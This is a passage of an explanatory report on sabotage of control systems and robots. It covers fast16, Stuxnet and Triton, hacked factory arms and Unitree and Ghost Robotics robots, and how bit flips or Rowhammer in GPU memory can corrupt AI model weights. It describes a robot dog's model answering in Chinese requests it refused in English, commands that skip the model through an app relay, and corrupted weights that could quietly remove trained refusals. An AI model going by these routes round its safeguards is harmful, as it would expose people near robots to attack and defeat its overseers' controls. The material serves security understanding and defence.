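Nobody has established that fast16 caused physical damage. SentinelOne wrote that such errors could degrade engineered systems or contribute to a catastrophe, but it based this on what the code could do. Albright highly doubts that faulty results ever reached a real device. He expects that the engineers saw bad results and lost time trying to fix a problem that did not exist. It isn't clear that the victims ever found the malware, so his account is also inferred from the code.

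#### Who made it, and for whom

Iran is the most likely target. Zetter writes that nuclear experts are certain of it, but Albright told her he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, published in Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, calls Iran a "credible target". The case for Iran rests on the timing, the focus on uranium, and academic publications that place both programs in Iran at the time.

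One difficulty is that US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the build dates. Albright believes Iran continued the research on a much smaller scale, using computer simulations instead of physical tests. If so, the simulations would have been especially valuable and an obvious target for sabotage.

The main evidence that fast16 came from the US is one line in a leaked file. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file lists drivers that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, with instructions on which to treat as friendly and when to pull back to avoid conflicting with another country's operation. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on".

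This is good evidence that the NSA knew of fast16 and did not regard it as a threat. It is weaker evidence about who wrote fast16, because the agency would also want its operators to leave an ally's malware alone. Zetter concludes that the author was probably the United States, Israel or another ally. SentinelOne found traces of old Unix programming tools in the code and associates them with government or military engineering, but they do not identify a particular country. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment to Fountain, and the Israeli military did not respond.

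Guerrero-Saade noticed the name in the leaked file. In 2019 he found a sample on VirusTotal, an online service that scans suspicious files, where someone had uploaded it in October 2017. According to Zetter, he and a colleague couldn't work out its purpose for years and finally used AI to analyse it.

SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, but that is true only if one dates Stuxnet from its discovery in 2010. Zetter argues that the two were in development at the same time, because someone had registered internet domains for controlling Stuxnet by November 2005.

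### Stuxnet: two attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet targeted the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its lighter form from its heavier one. Pipes and valves connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the valves and motors. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes the malware's purpose as changing the code in such controllers and hiding the changes from the operator.

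*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two Stuxnet attacks that many accounts treat as one. The first raised the pressure in the centrifuges, and the second changed their speed. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that the pressure attack was about an order of magnitude more complex and stealthy than the speed attack.

#### The pressure attack

The pressure attack took over the controllers of the plant's protection system, which closes valves to isolate a failing centrifuge from its neighbours. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a version of the attack that closed 330 valves on 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges and left the valves on the other 54 open. The attack ended after a fixed time or when certain conditions arose, such as pressure reaching five times its normal value near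 the point where gas enters the cascade.

The fivefold limit matters because the gas turns solid at high enough pressure. The Institute estimates that the pressure at the centrifuge wall is normally 20 to 30 torr and that the gas solidifies at about 130 torr. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, so the limit is close to the point where solid material would start to collect on the fast-spinning rotor.

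Langner thinks the attackers meant to stay below that point. In a passage in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*, he argues that solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and that Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He takes the close monitoring of pressure as a sign that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during an attack. It is unclear how safe the attackers' margin was, since a fivefold rise from the top of the Institute's range would exceed 130 torr.

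According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, the malware recorded snapshots of the plant running normally. During an attack, it sent these recorded values to the operators' screens and the protection program in place of live ones. The operators therefore had little chance of noticing what was happening, and the protection program kept applying its limits to measurements taken before the attack.

Researchers disagreed at first about whether this attack could have worked. *Symantec dossier updated* (2011), a blog post on control-system security, reports that Symantec considered the code incomplete because a block of data was missing, and that Langner disputed this. Symantec later obtained an older version of Stuxnet in which the attack was fully operational. The newer version it had analysed first contained the same attack, but disabled.

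The two versions also differed in how they spread. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's report on the older version, that it spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. An engineer could therefore carry it to a controller during ordinary work.

#### The speed attack

The later attack altered the settings of frequency converters, which control the speed of the centrifuge motors. According to Falliere and colleagues, Stuxnet contained the first rootkit for industrial controllers. A rootkit conceals other software, and this one hid the added code from engineers who used an infected computer to read back a controller's program.

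It is not certain how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant?* matches the frequencies in the code to the IR-1, the type of centrifuge at Natanz. About 1,000 of these centrifuges were lost in a fairly short time. The report concludes only that Stuxnet could have been the cause, since the IR-1s had also had mechanical failures and operating problems.

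The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) is more direct about the limits of the evidence. Cameras had recorded objects leaving the plant, but the group could not tell whether they were damaged centrifuges. It maintained that the code proves what Stuxnet's developers intended, even if nobody can say for sure what the malware did at Natanz.

Zetter attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and says it was meant to cause gradual damage that engineers could not trace to a cause. It went undetected for three years, until it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. The attackers had failed to contain it, but their deception inside the plant seems to have kept working. The harm continued after the discovery, because Iranian engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage behind any glitch.

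### Triton: malware in the safety controllers

A safety instrumented system does for an industrial plant what the separate safety function does for the cup-washing robot. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that the system monitors values such as pressure and temperature, and that it raises an alarm and brings the plant to a safe state if they leave their permitted range. For example, if a furnace overheats, the system can cut off the fuel even if the ordinary control computers are still commanding more heat.

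In 2017 intruders got into the safety system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Earlier reports identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, according to Hart Energy, though the US indictment does not name it. Its safety controllers were Schneider Electric's Triconex units, which Cisco says are used at more than 15,000 sites.

The intruders gained remote access to the workstation that engineers use to program these controllers. A physical key switch should have stopped them, because a controller accepts new code only when its key is turned to "program". Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports that some of the controllers were running in program mode. The intruders installed an early version of Triton on one of these, which was connected to sulfur recovery and burner management systems.

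*MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that Triton, also called HatMan, modifies the controller's firmware in memory to add its own functions. According to a Justice Department statement quoted by Threatpost, the purpose was to make the plant run unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally", which would have hidden the failure of its safety function.

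#### Why the plant shut down

According to the Justice Department, Triton instead caused a fault, and the plant's safety systems responded with two automatic emergency shutdowns. Dark Reading reports that the first came within minutes of the installation, but the intruders kept their access. Several weeks later they installed password-stealing malware on the plant's historian, the server that stores its operating records, then installed Triton again. The second shutdown came on the evening of 4 August 2017. Threatpost, citing an E&E News investigation, reports that the engineers on the weekend shift did not know what was happening.

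A Triconex controller contains redundant processors that run the same application code and compare it. The security firm FireEye, whose Mandiant team investigated the incident, traced the August shutdown to a failed validation check of the code between these processors, as quoted in CircleID's *Triton cyberattack causes disruption to critical infrastructure* (2017). Some controllers then went into a failed safe state, which automatically shut down the process. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a US analysis of the incident, also links the shutdown to failed code validation.

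This kind of check detects differences between the processors' code, but it can't distinguish malware from an accidental memory fault. If the intruders had altered every copy in the same way, the copies would have matched and the check might have passed. Two sensors with the same false reading escape a residual test for the same reason.

The attackers probably stopped the plant by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage, according to a FireEye assessment made with "moderate confidence" and quoted in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The check worked, but the malware was unfinished. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*, the US government's first analysis, warned that there was no reason to think the malware's bugs remained unfixed.

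It mattered just as much that the controllers stopped the plant when they found a mismatch. The comparison could not show what was wrong, so an alarm alone would have left the process running without protection while engineers looked for the cause. Stopping the plant meant losing production, and it did not remove the intruders, who were able to install Triton again after the first shutdown.

#### The charges and the precautions

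In March 2022 the US government made public its charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, whom Fortune (2022) describes as a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. The charges also cover failed attempts in 2018 to break into a US company with similar refineries. An indictment contains allegations, not a court's findings, but the US government has separately attributed Triton to the institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*.

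According to the FBI notice, Triton also fitted only one controller model with a small range of firmware versions, so it would have needed changes to work on most other safety systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants with these controllers to remove the key and store it securely, and to display an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. The alarm would address the mistake at the refinery, because a controller in program mode otherwise works normally and nobody has a reason to check the switch.

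### Where each attack entered the enforcement chain

The attacks corrupted different steps, and people therefore saw different things.

| Attack | Step corrupted | What people saw | Physical result | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | Estimating, in a simulation at the design stage | Altered pressure values, the same on every infected computer | None established | A researcher followed up a name in a leaked NSA file |
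| Stuxnet, pressure attack | Sensing and acting: the protection program received old values while the malware moved the valves | Recorded normal values | Probably extra wear on rotors, extent unknown | Symantec obtained an older version of known malware |
| Stuxnet, speed attack | Acting, with false reports about the controller's code | A controller program that looked unaltered | Possibly about 1,000 centrifuges lost | The malware spread beyond the plant |
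| Triton | Checking, in the safety controller's firmware | Nothing unusual until the shutdowns | The refinery stopped twice | The controller's own processors disagreed |

Stuxnet's pressure attack most resembles the robot arm whose scanner reads 0.50 m too far. An independent pressure gauge would have shown a different reading from the operators' screens, but another screen connected to the same controllers would not have.

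fast16 entered the chain much earlier, before there was a machine to protect. Engineers also use simulations to set safety limits, and a limit that comes from a corrupted calculation is wrong from the first day. Suppose altered software had told the designers of the robot arm that it needs 0.20 m to brake when it really needs 0.35 m. The stored distance of 1.10 m would then be 0.15 m too short, and comparing it with the original settings would find no tampering, because the original settings contain the error. A braking test on the real arm would reveal it. There is no evidence that anyone used fast16 this way, but LS-DYNA is a standard tool for work on vehicle crashes, so the route is not far-fetched.

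Triton attacked the safety system itself. ICS-CERT called the ability to control a safety system directly "nearly unprecedented", and the obvious precedent is Stuxnet's attack on the protection system at Natanz. The two attacks had opposite outcomes, partly because the controllers handled the change differently. At Natanz, the protection program received plausible values, so nothing triggered it. At the refinery, the processors held code that did not match.

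Defeating a safety rule can take less skill than these cases suggest. The developers of fast16 and Stuxnet needed expert knowledge of a particular physical process because they wanted a precise effect that engineers would not recognise as sabotage. An attacker who wants a robot to fail in any way, and does not mind being discovered, could manage with much less knowledge.

Three cases also don't show how common such malware is, because the known cases are those in which something went wrong for the attackers. Stuxnet spread too far, Triton caused a fault, and fast16 came to light through a theft from the NSA. Malware may go unnoticed even after it is uploaded to a scanning service. The fast16 sample had been on VirusTotal for more than eight years when SentinelOne published its report, and only one of the service's antivirus engines classed it as malicious, with limited confidence.

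## What can altered controller software make a robot do?

Altered software can make a robot move wrongly, ignore its operator or display a false state. Many industrial robots also have a separate safety controller, like the ones Triton attacked at the refinery, and whether anyone gets hurt often depends on whether that controller still works.

### The layers of a robot

A robot's control system has several layers. A planner, which in newer robots may be a language model, chooses a task such as putting a cup on a shelf. The main computer runs the robot's programs, stores its settings and passes messages between its parts. A motion controller turns the task into a path and calculates, many times a second, where each joint should be. Motor drives then set the current in each motor. Some robots also have a separate safety controller, which monitors hazards and can cut the power or apply the brakes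 without help from the other layers.

| Layer | What an intruder who controls it can do | What may still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Planner or language model | Choose a dangerous task | Checks on the plan and on each command |
| Main computer | Send movements without the planner, change settings, falsify the display | Limits in the motion controller and drives, and the safety controller |
| Motion controller | Make the joints follow a different path or speed from the approved one | Limits in the drives, and the safety controller |
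| Motor drives | Ignore a software stop, or push harder than commanded | A safety controller that cuts the power or applies the brakes |
| Safety controller | Prevent a necessary stop, or cause needless ones | Fences and mechanical stops |

As with the cup-washing robot, an intruder who controls only the planner, for instance through a backdoor in its model, still has to get past the later checks. But an intruder who controls the main computer can bypass the planner and any refusals trained into it.

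Even an intact safety controller protects people only from the hazards it monitors. In the earlier separation example, the arm moves at 1.0 m/s and must begin to stop when a person comes within 1.10 m. Suppose altered motion software doubles the speed to 2.0 m/s. If the brakes slow the arm at the same rate as before, it needs about 0.6 s and 0.80 m to stop, instead of 0.3 s and 0.20 m. The required distance becomes

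1.12 + 0.20 + 0.80 + 0.16 = 2.28 m

A safety controller that monitors only distance would still order the stop at 1.10 m, which is far too late. The controller also has to monitor the arm's speed, using a sensor whose data do not pass through the altered software.

### Tests on a factory arm in 2017

In 2017 Maggi, Quarta and colleagues from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro showed in *Rogue Robots* what an intruder could do to an ordinary factory robot. They tested an ABB IRB 140, an arm with six joints that carries up to 6 kg and has to work inside a cage. Operators program and watch it through a teach pendant, a handheld unit with a screen and a joystick.

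The researchers assumed an intruder who could reach the robot's controller over a network but had no valid password. They found that the intruder could take over the main computer and, through it, the rest of the controller, because the controller's parts trusted each other's messages and loaded firmware without checking for a digital signature to show who released it.

Maggi and colleagues describe five classes of attack. An intruder can change the settings of the control loops, which keep each joint on its path, or the calibration data, which correct known errors in the sensors. The intruder can also rewrite the robot's program, for example to put a small flaw into every product. The last two attacks are to falsify the robot's state as shown to the operator and to change its true state, for example by switching it from manual to automatic mode while someone is standing next to it.

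#### Loss of accuracy

To test the first class of attack, the researchers halved a single number, the proportional gain of the arm's first joint. The gain determines how strongly the controller corrects an error in the joint's position. In the simplest controller of this kind, a joint moves at a speed of

v = K × e

where K is the gain and e is how far the joint is behind its target. A joint that follows a steadily moving target therefore runs 1/K seconds late. If K is 20 per second for every joint, they all run 0.05 s late, and the tool follows the right path with a slight delay. If someone halves K for one joint, that joint runs 0.1 s late while the others still run 0.05 s late, so the tool leaves its path. The IRB 140's controller is more elaborate than this, but a weaker correction in one joint distorts its path too.

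When the researchers told the arm to move in a straight line, the change made it stray by less than 2 mm. An operator standing beside it would not have noticed, but the error could ruin a workpiece. The job's program was unchanged, so an engineer inspecting it would have found nothing wrong.

Two millimetres make little difference to a person a metre away, but the control settings also include the arm's speed limit in manual mode and the timing of its brakes. Maggi and colleagues think an intruder who changed these might be able to bypass safety measures, but they don't describe testing it.

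The researchers also prepared altered calibration files that would have forced the motors past their physical limits. They did not start the arm with these files because it might have destroyed itself. The technician who normally operated the arm looked at the files and confirmed that their effect would be destructive. The controller had its own checks on speed and position, but the researchers concluded from its code that an intruder in the main computer could bypass them.

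#### A false display, and ABB's reply

In another test, the researchers altered the firmware of the teach pendant. Its screen then showed the motors as off while the arm was in automatic mode with its motors on. Someone who believed the screen might walk up to an arm that an intruder could move at any moment.

ABB replied that the display is for information only and is not part of the safety system. The rules require a guard around the arm's working area, and anyone who enters while the arm is in automatic mode triggers a protective stop, whatever the pendant shows. By ABB's account, the attack reached the main computer and the pendant but not the separate safety function.

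The researchers answered that some factories break the rules, and their survey of robot users found installations where users had chosen to depart from regulations and standards. The researchers also ran their tests of a false display and a changed state on a noncompliant installation. ABB's reply is convincing for an arm with a working guard, but if someone has removed the guard or switched it off, a worker may have only the display to rely on.

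Maggi and colleagues also warned that makers were moving safety features from fixed wiring into software. Some robots designed to work beside people used an on-screen panel instead of a physical switch to change between manual and automatic mode. Some makers implemented the emergency stop in software, and at least one sold a wireless pendant. An intruder who interferes with that software or wireless link may be able to block the emergency stop.

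### Takeovers of walking robots

Security researchers have since found ways to take over walking robots, which are often uncaged. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models from the Chinese company Unitree: the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. Anyone within Bluetooth range could gain root access, the highest level of permission, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, recorded in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) that the models had the same flaw because they share firmware. CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.

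The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. But Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an intruder could install hidden software that stops the robot from accepting new firmware, which would block the usual repair. Infected robots could also infect others nearby.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, and went public after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He said owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

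Updates are a safe remedy only if the robot can verify that they are genuine. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) described a weakness in how Unitree protected its firmware updates, which meant that a robot might accept an altered one. The weakness appeared to affect all of the company's current products. At the time, nobody had publicly documented a way to get an altered update into a robot, which a complete attack would also require.

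In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain root access, both on the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One works over a network, and the other requires the attacker to start within Bluetooth range. Both give access to the robot's "Locomotion PC", which controls its motors, camera and speaker, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in Russian. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed that one robot could attack another automatically, but he tested this on only two robots in the same room.

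The Bluetooth attack depended partly on a Unitree cloud service that answered requests about a robot without checking whether the account owned it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree corrected this in July, before the disclosure. An attacker would now need an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The remaining flaws were in the robot's firmware, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) lists as vulnerable up to version 1.5.2. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked the fix himself.

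These reports show that an intruder could control the robots' computers, including the one that drives the motors on the G1 EDU. They do not say whether the robots have a separate safety function or, if they do, whether the takeover reached it. Such a function is also harder to design for a humanoid than for a factory arm, because an arm stays in place with its brakes on, while a standing humanoid that loses power may fall on someone.

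### A factory robot and a remote-controlled robot dog

Universal Robots designs its arms to work near people, so a person may already be within reach when an intruder takes control of one. In 2026 Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty reported a flaw, CVE-2026-8153, in PolyScope 5, the software that runs these arms. According to TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'*, an attacker without a password could completely compromise the robot's controller. The attack required a particular remote-control service to be switched on and reachable by the attacker over the network. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, but owners have to install the update.

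TechRadar warns that a compromised arm could injure people nearby, but does not say whether the flaw gave access to the arm's separate safety function. The phrase "complete compromise of the controller" does not answer this, because the safety function may or may not share sensors or settings with the compromised software.

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from the US company Ghost Robotics. It raises a different problem because its operator controls it from a distance. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) reported that an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot. INCIBE also warned that another flaw could lead to damage to the robot or its surroundings.

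In July, a second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), described three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its camera feeds, steer it, manage its sensors and send stop and emergency-stop commands, all without logging in. An attacker with a modified app could join a session without the operator noticing. Someone on the local network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE had no report of a fix for the flaws in either advisory.

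An attacker who sends an emergency stop interrupts the robot's work, which may be only a nuisance. Disconnecting the operator is more dangerous, because an emergency stop sent through the app may then never reach the robot. A stop button on the robot's body or a separate radio link might still work, but INCIBE does not say whether the Vision 60 has either, or whether the flaws affect any separate safety function.

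### Ten flaws in a robot dog that can talk

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines everything around the AI model in a Unitree Go2, a robot dog that can hold a conversation. It reports ten flaws, the "Ten Deadly Sins", nine of which were outside the model.

The model rejected inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent requests in Chinese with insults and role-play. The researchers suggest that the two languages pass through different filters or models. They warn that this inconsistency could also lead to unsafe movements, but they report effects only in conversation.

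Five of the other flaws were in the wireless setup and network connection. They included a secret key shared by every Go2 and a weak factory password that owners did not have to change. Three more, in the phone app and cloud service, could let a stranger send commands to the robot, claim a robot that had no registered owner, or remove the owner's access. The last was an unprotected USB connection through which someone with physical access to the robot could copy and replace its firmware.

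The phone app shows most clearly how a restriction can fail while the model works as designed. The app's relay, which passes commands to the robot, accepted commands from any other app on the same phone. Suppose the owner asks the robot dog to run at a visitor, and the model refuses. A malicious app could still send that movement through the relay, and the robot would receive it as an ordinary command from its owner. Better training of the model would not prevent this, because the command never passes through the model, although the robot's obstacle detection might still stop the movement.

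An intruder who logged in with the factory password could do more damage. Huang and colleagues write that the intruder could change the control programs, replace the firmware or disable "safety subsystems", but they do not specify which subsystems. Their description of the Go2 includes motor controllers and a radar that detects obstacles, but no separate safety controller. If obstacle detection is the main protection and depends on software that an intruder can change, the intruder could disable it too.

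Huang and colleagues recommend giving each robot a different secret key, verifying the identity of everyone who sends commands, and protecting the firmware. They also advise makers to separate the parts that control dangerous movements from the software people use. If the other measures failed, an independent limit would still restrict what an intruder in the phone app could make the legs do.

The study covers only one robot, which the researchers chose partly because it is cheap and easy to obtain. It does not show how common such flaws are. But the Vision 60, made by a different company, also carried out commands without verifying who had sent them.

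### Why a count of flaws is not a count of injuries

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first figures, which use data up to 16 November. Of 255 records specific to robots, the group judged that 81 (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety. It had confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. In 167 cases, an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without a login or any action by the user.

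The security firm VicOne helped build the database, and the researchers behind VicOne LAB R7 organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the group's description of it. A security firm may benefit from concern about robots, but that does not make the figures wrong. The group stresses that the 81 records reflect its own analysis, not proven attacks.

Entries in the CVE list of flaws contain no information on risk, impact or fixes, according to the official explanation quoted in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a post about another database. Researchers add this information later, often using severity scores, and may disagree about it.

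The number of records does not measure how many machines are at risk either. One record may cover a robot owned by a few laboratories, while another covers hundreds of thousands of household devices. A researcher who found a flaw in Shark robot vacuums watched one region of their cloud service for 24 hours and saw about 674,000 machines send replies linked to the vulnerable feature. He tested the attack on only two vacuums, both his own, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, has since fixed the flaw in its cloud service.

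The count also depends on which robots researchers study. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A company with few records may have secure products, or its robots may be too expensive for researchers to buy.

A robot's software can have a flaw without any sign that anyone has exploited it. INCIBE lists no exploitation of the Vision 60 flaws. TechRadar's article reports no known exploitation of the flaw in Universal Robots' software, although its headline describes industrial robots as "targeted by malware". A successful attack injures someone only if a person is within the robot's reach and the remaining protections fail.

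The other 128 robot records lack confirmed evidence of a fix, but some of those flaws may have one that nobody has verified, like the firmware update for the G1 EDU. Even a confirmed fix does not protect a robot whose owner never installs it. The published totals do not show how many of the 81 most serious records are among the 128, so the overlap could be anywhere from none to all 81.

A lack of reported injuries would not prove that attacks are rare, because investigators might mistake an attack for a mechanical fault or a worker's error. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how many robots of each model are in use, how often people work near them, and how often accident investigators check the firmware.

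## What happens to an AI model's trained restrictions when its weights are corrupted?

A stranger who sends commands through the Go2's phone app bypasses the robot's AI model. Someone can also corrupt the model itself, which threatens chatbots as well as robots. A model's trained refusals depend on its weights, which are ordinary numbers stored in a file and, while the model runs, in a computer's memory.

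### Why a refusal has no line of its own

To train a language model to refuse certain requests, developers give it examples of requests and the answers they want, and a training program adjusts the model's weights until such answers become more likely. The model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one by multiplying and adding a very large number of weights. The same weights also produce its grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. A trained refusal is therefore a tendency of the whole calculation, with no single line of code that a reviewer can find and test, as there may be in a conventional program.

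A model can lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests while the rest of it seems fine, as a simplified example shows. Let r be the model's score for starting a refusal minus its score for starting an answer, so the model refuses when r is above zero. Suppose r is +1 for a dangerous request and −4 for a soup recipe request. If a change in the weights lowers r by 2 for every request, the values become −1 and −6, and the model answers both. The owner still gets the soup recipe and has no reason to suspect a problem. If the change instead raises r by 5, the values become +6 and +1, and the owner notices at once because the model refuses to discuss soup.

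Corrupting a real model's weights would rarely affect every request equally. Some corruption visibly breaks the model. Other corruption removes a restriction but leaves ordinary answers intact, so tests of the model's general ability may not reveal the failure.

### What one wrong bit can do

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction F. For most numbers, the value is

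(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

The number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, so E is 14 and the value is 2^(−1). Changing the first exponent bit gives 11110, so E becomes 30 and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Changing any other bit alters the weight much less.

| Bit that changes in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | About 0.5005 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1 |
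| Sign | −0.5 |
| First bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights as whole numbers from −128 to 127, which the computer multiplies by a scale factor. One wrong bit can then change a stored number by at most 128, but this can still ruin the model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) changed a single bit in Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, and its perplexity rose from 6.13 to about 428,000. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. Random guessing among Qwen2.5's roughly 150,000 tokens would score better than the corrupted model did.

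The damage from a corrupted weight depends on the input the model multiplies by it. If the input is x, an error of ΔW in the weight changes the result by x × ΔW. In one layer of OPT-125M, a much smaller model, most inputs lie between about −0.2 and 0.2, but one channel (a position in the list of inputs) reaches about 6, so the same weight error does at least 30 times as much damage there. Liu and Chen confirmed three cases in which corrupting one bit ruined a model, all involving channels among the largest 0.3% in their layer.

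### Errors without an intruder

Hardware errors can accidentally corrupt a model. Liu and Chen mention cosmic radiation and very low supply voltages as causes of wrong bits in memory. A faulty processor can also return a wrong result without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption.

If a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the error may spoil only one answer, but a wrong bit in the stored weights affects every answer until someone reloads the model. An error during training can last even longer, because the training program may use the wrong result to adjust the weights and then save them. The official file then contains the error, and there is no clean copy to compare it with.

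To test how well models withstand random errors, Liu and Chen gave each bit of the main weights a 3 in 10,000 chance of changing. In Qwen2.5-7B, this produced about 15.7 million wrong bits per trial. Perplexity rose above 100, which they counted as a failure, in 34 of 1,000 trials. The similarly sized Llama-2-7B failed only once in 1,000 trials with about as many wrong bits. The same model can keep working with millions of wrong bits and fail because of a single one, so the position of an error matters far more than the number of errors.

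These trials were a stress test, and their error rate is not an estimate of how often real hardware fails. They also measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that normally scores about 6 could have reached 50 without counting as a failure, and one that still scored 6 might have refused fewer dangerous requests than before. Random errors would be unlikely to remove only a model's refusals, but an intruder can search for a change that does.

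### Deliberate errors in a graphics processor's memory

Most large AI models run on graphics processors, whose memory can have a weakness called Rowhammer. A program that reads some rows of memory cells rapidly enough can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring rows and change bits it has no permission to alter. Researchers had studied the problem in the memory of ordinary processors since 2014, and *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000.

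Lin and colleagues found only eight bits that they could change in the four sections of memory they tested. By changing one bit, the first exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight, they reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percentage points. All five ended below 1%, according to the project's website. An owner would quickly notice a drop from 80% to 0.1%. The models only classified images, so the experiment could not test refusals.

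The attack works only if the attacker can run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, which is sometimes possible when cloud customers take turns using a card. The victim's weights must also be stored in one of the few vulnerable memory locations, and the card's error correction must be off. The researchers found no flipped bits on an RTX 3080 or an A100, but they tested few cards.

#### What error correction can and cannot repair

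Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. Researchers believe cards like the A6000 add one byte of check bits to every 16 bytes of data, or eight 16-bit weights. Designers choose the check bits so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits.

If one bit is wrong, the block differs from its original pattern by one bit and from any other valid pattern by at least three, so the memory can restore it. If two bits are wrong, the block may be equally close to two valid patterns, so the memory can only report an error. If three bits are wrong, the block may be one bit away from the wrong valid pattern. The memory then changes the block to that pattern, as if correcting a single-bit error, and reports nothing unusual.

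Every error in the 2025 experiments was a single wrong bit, which error correction would have repaired. Nvidia recommended turning error correction on, although this can slow the A6000 by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of its memory.

A stronger attack has since shown that error correction is not always enough. With it turned off, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 wrong bits per gigabyte on four models of Nvidia card, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the first attack. In 387 cases, two of the wrong bits were in the same 16-byte block, and in two cases, three were.

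The A6000 was the only card on which the researchers could test the attack with error correction turned on. The attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour and produced one silent error. An uncorrectable error is visible because it stops every program on the card until someone resets it. However, the researchers also used both kinds of error to gain full control of the computer that contained the card. An intruder with that much control can replace the whole model or alter the programs around it instead of changing weights one bit at a time.

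Lin and colleagues' attack produced no wrong bits on the cards they tested with HBM, a type of memory common in data centres, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. Hellstrom (2025), in *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards*, notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations have error correction built into their memory chips and switched on by default. Lin and colleagues warn that several wrong bits at once could defeat this protection, but they have not demonstrated this on those cards.

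Nvidia updated its advice in August 2026. According to a security notice from OSG (2026), whose members share computers for research, Nvidia still recommends error correction, but combined with hardware limits on which parts of the main computer's memory the card can access. It also advises owners to watch for unusual error counts and unexpected resets. A new driver cannot fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the hardware. Monitoring error counts misses silent errors, and *GPUThor* found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

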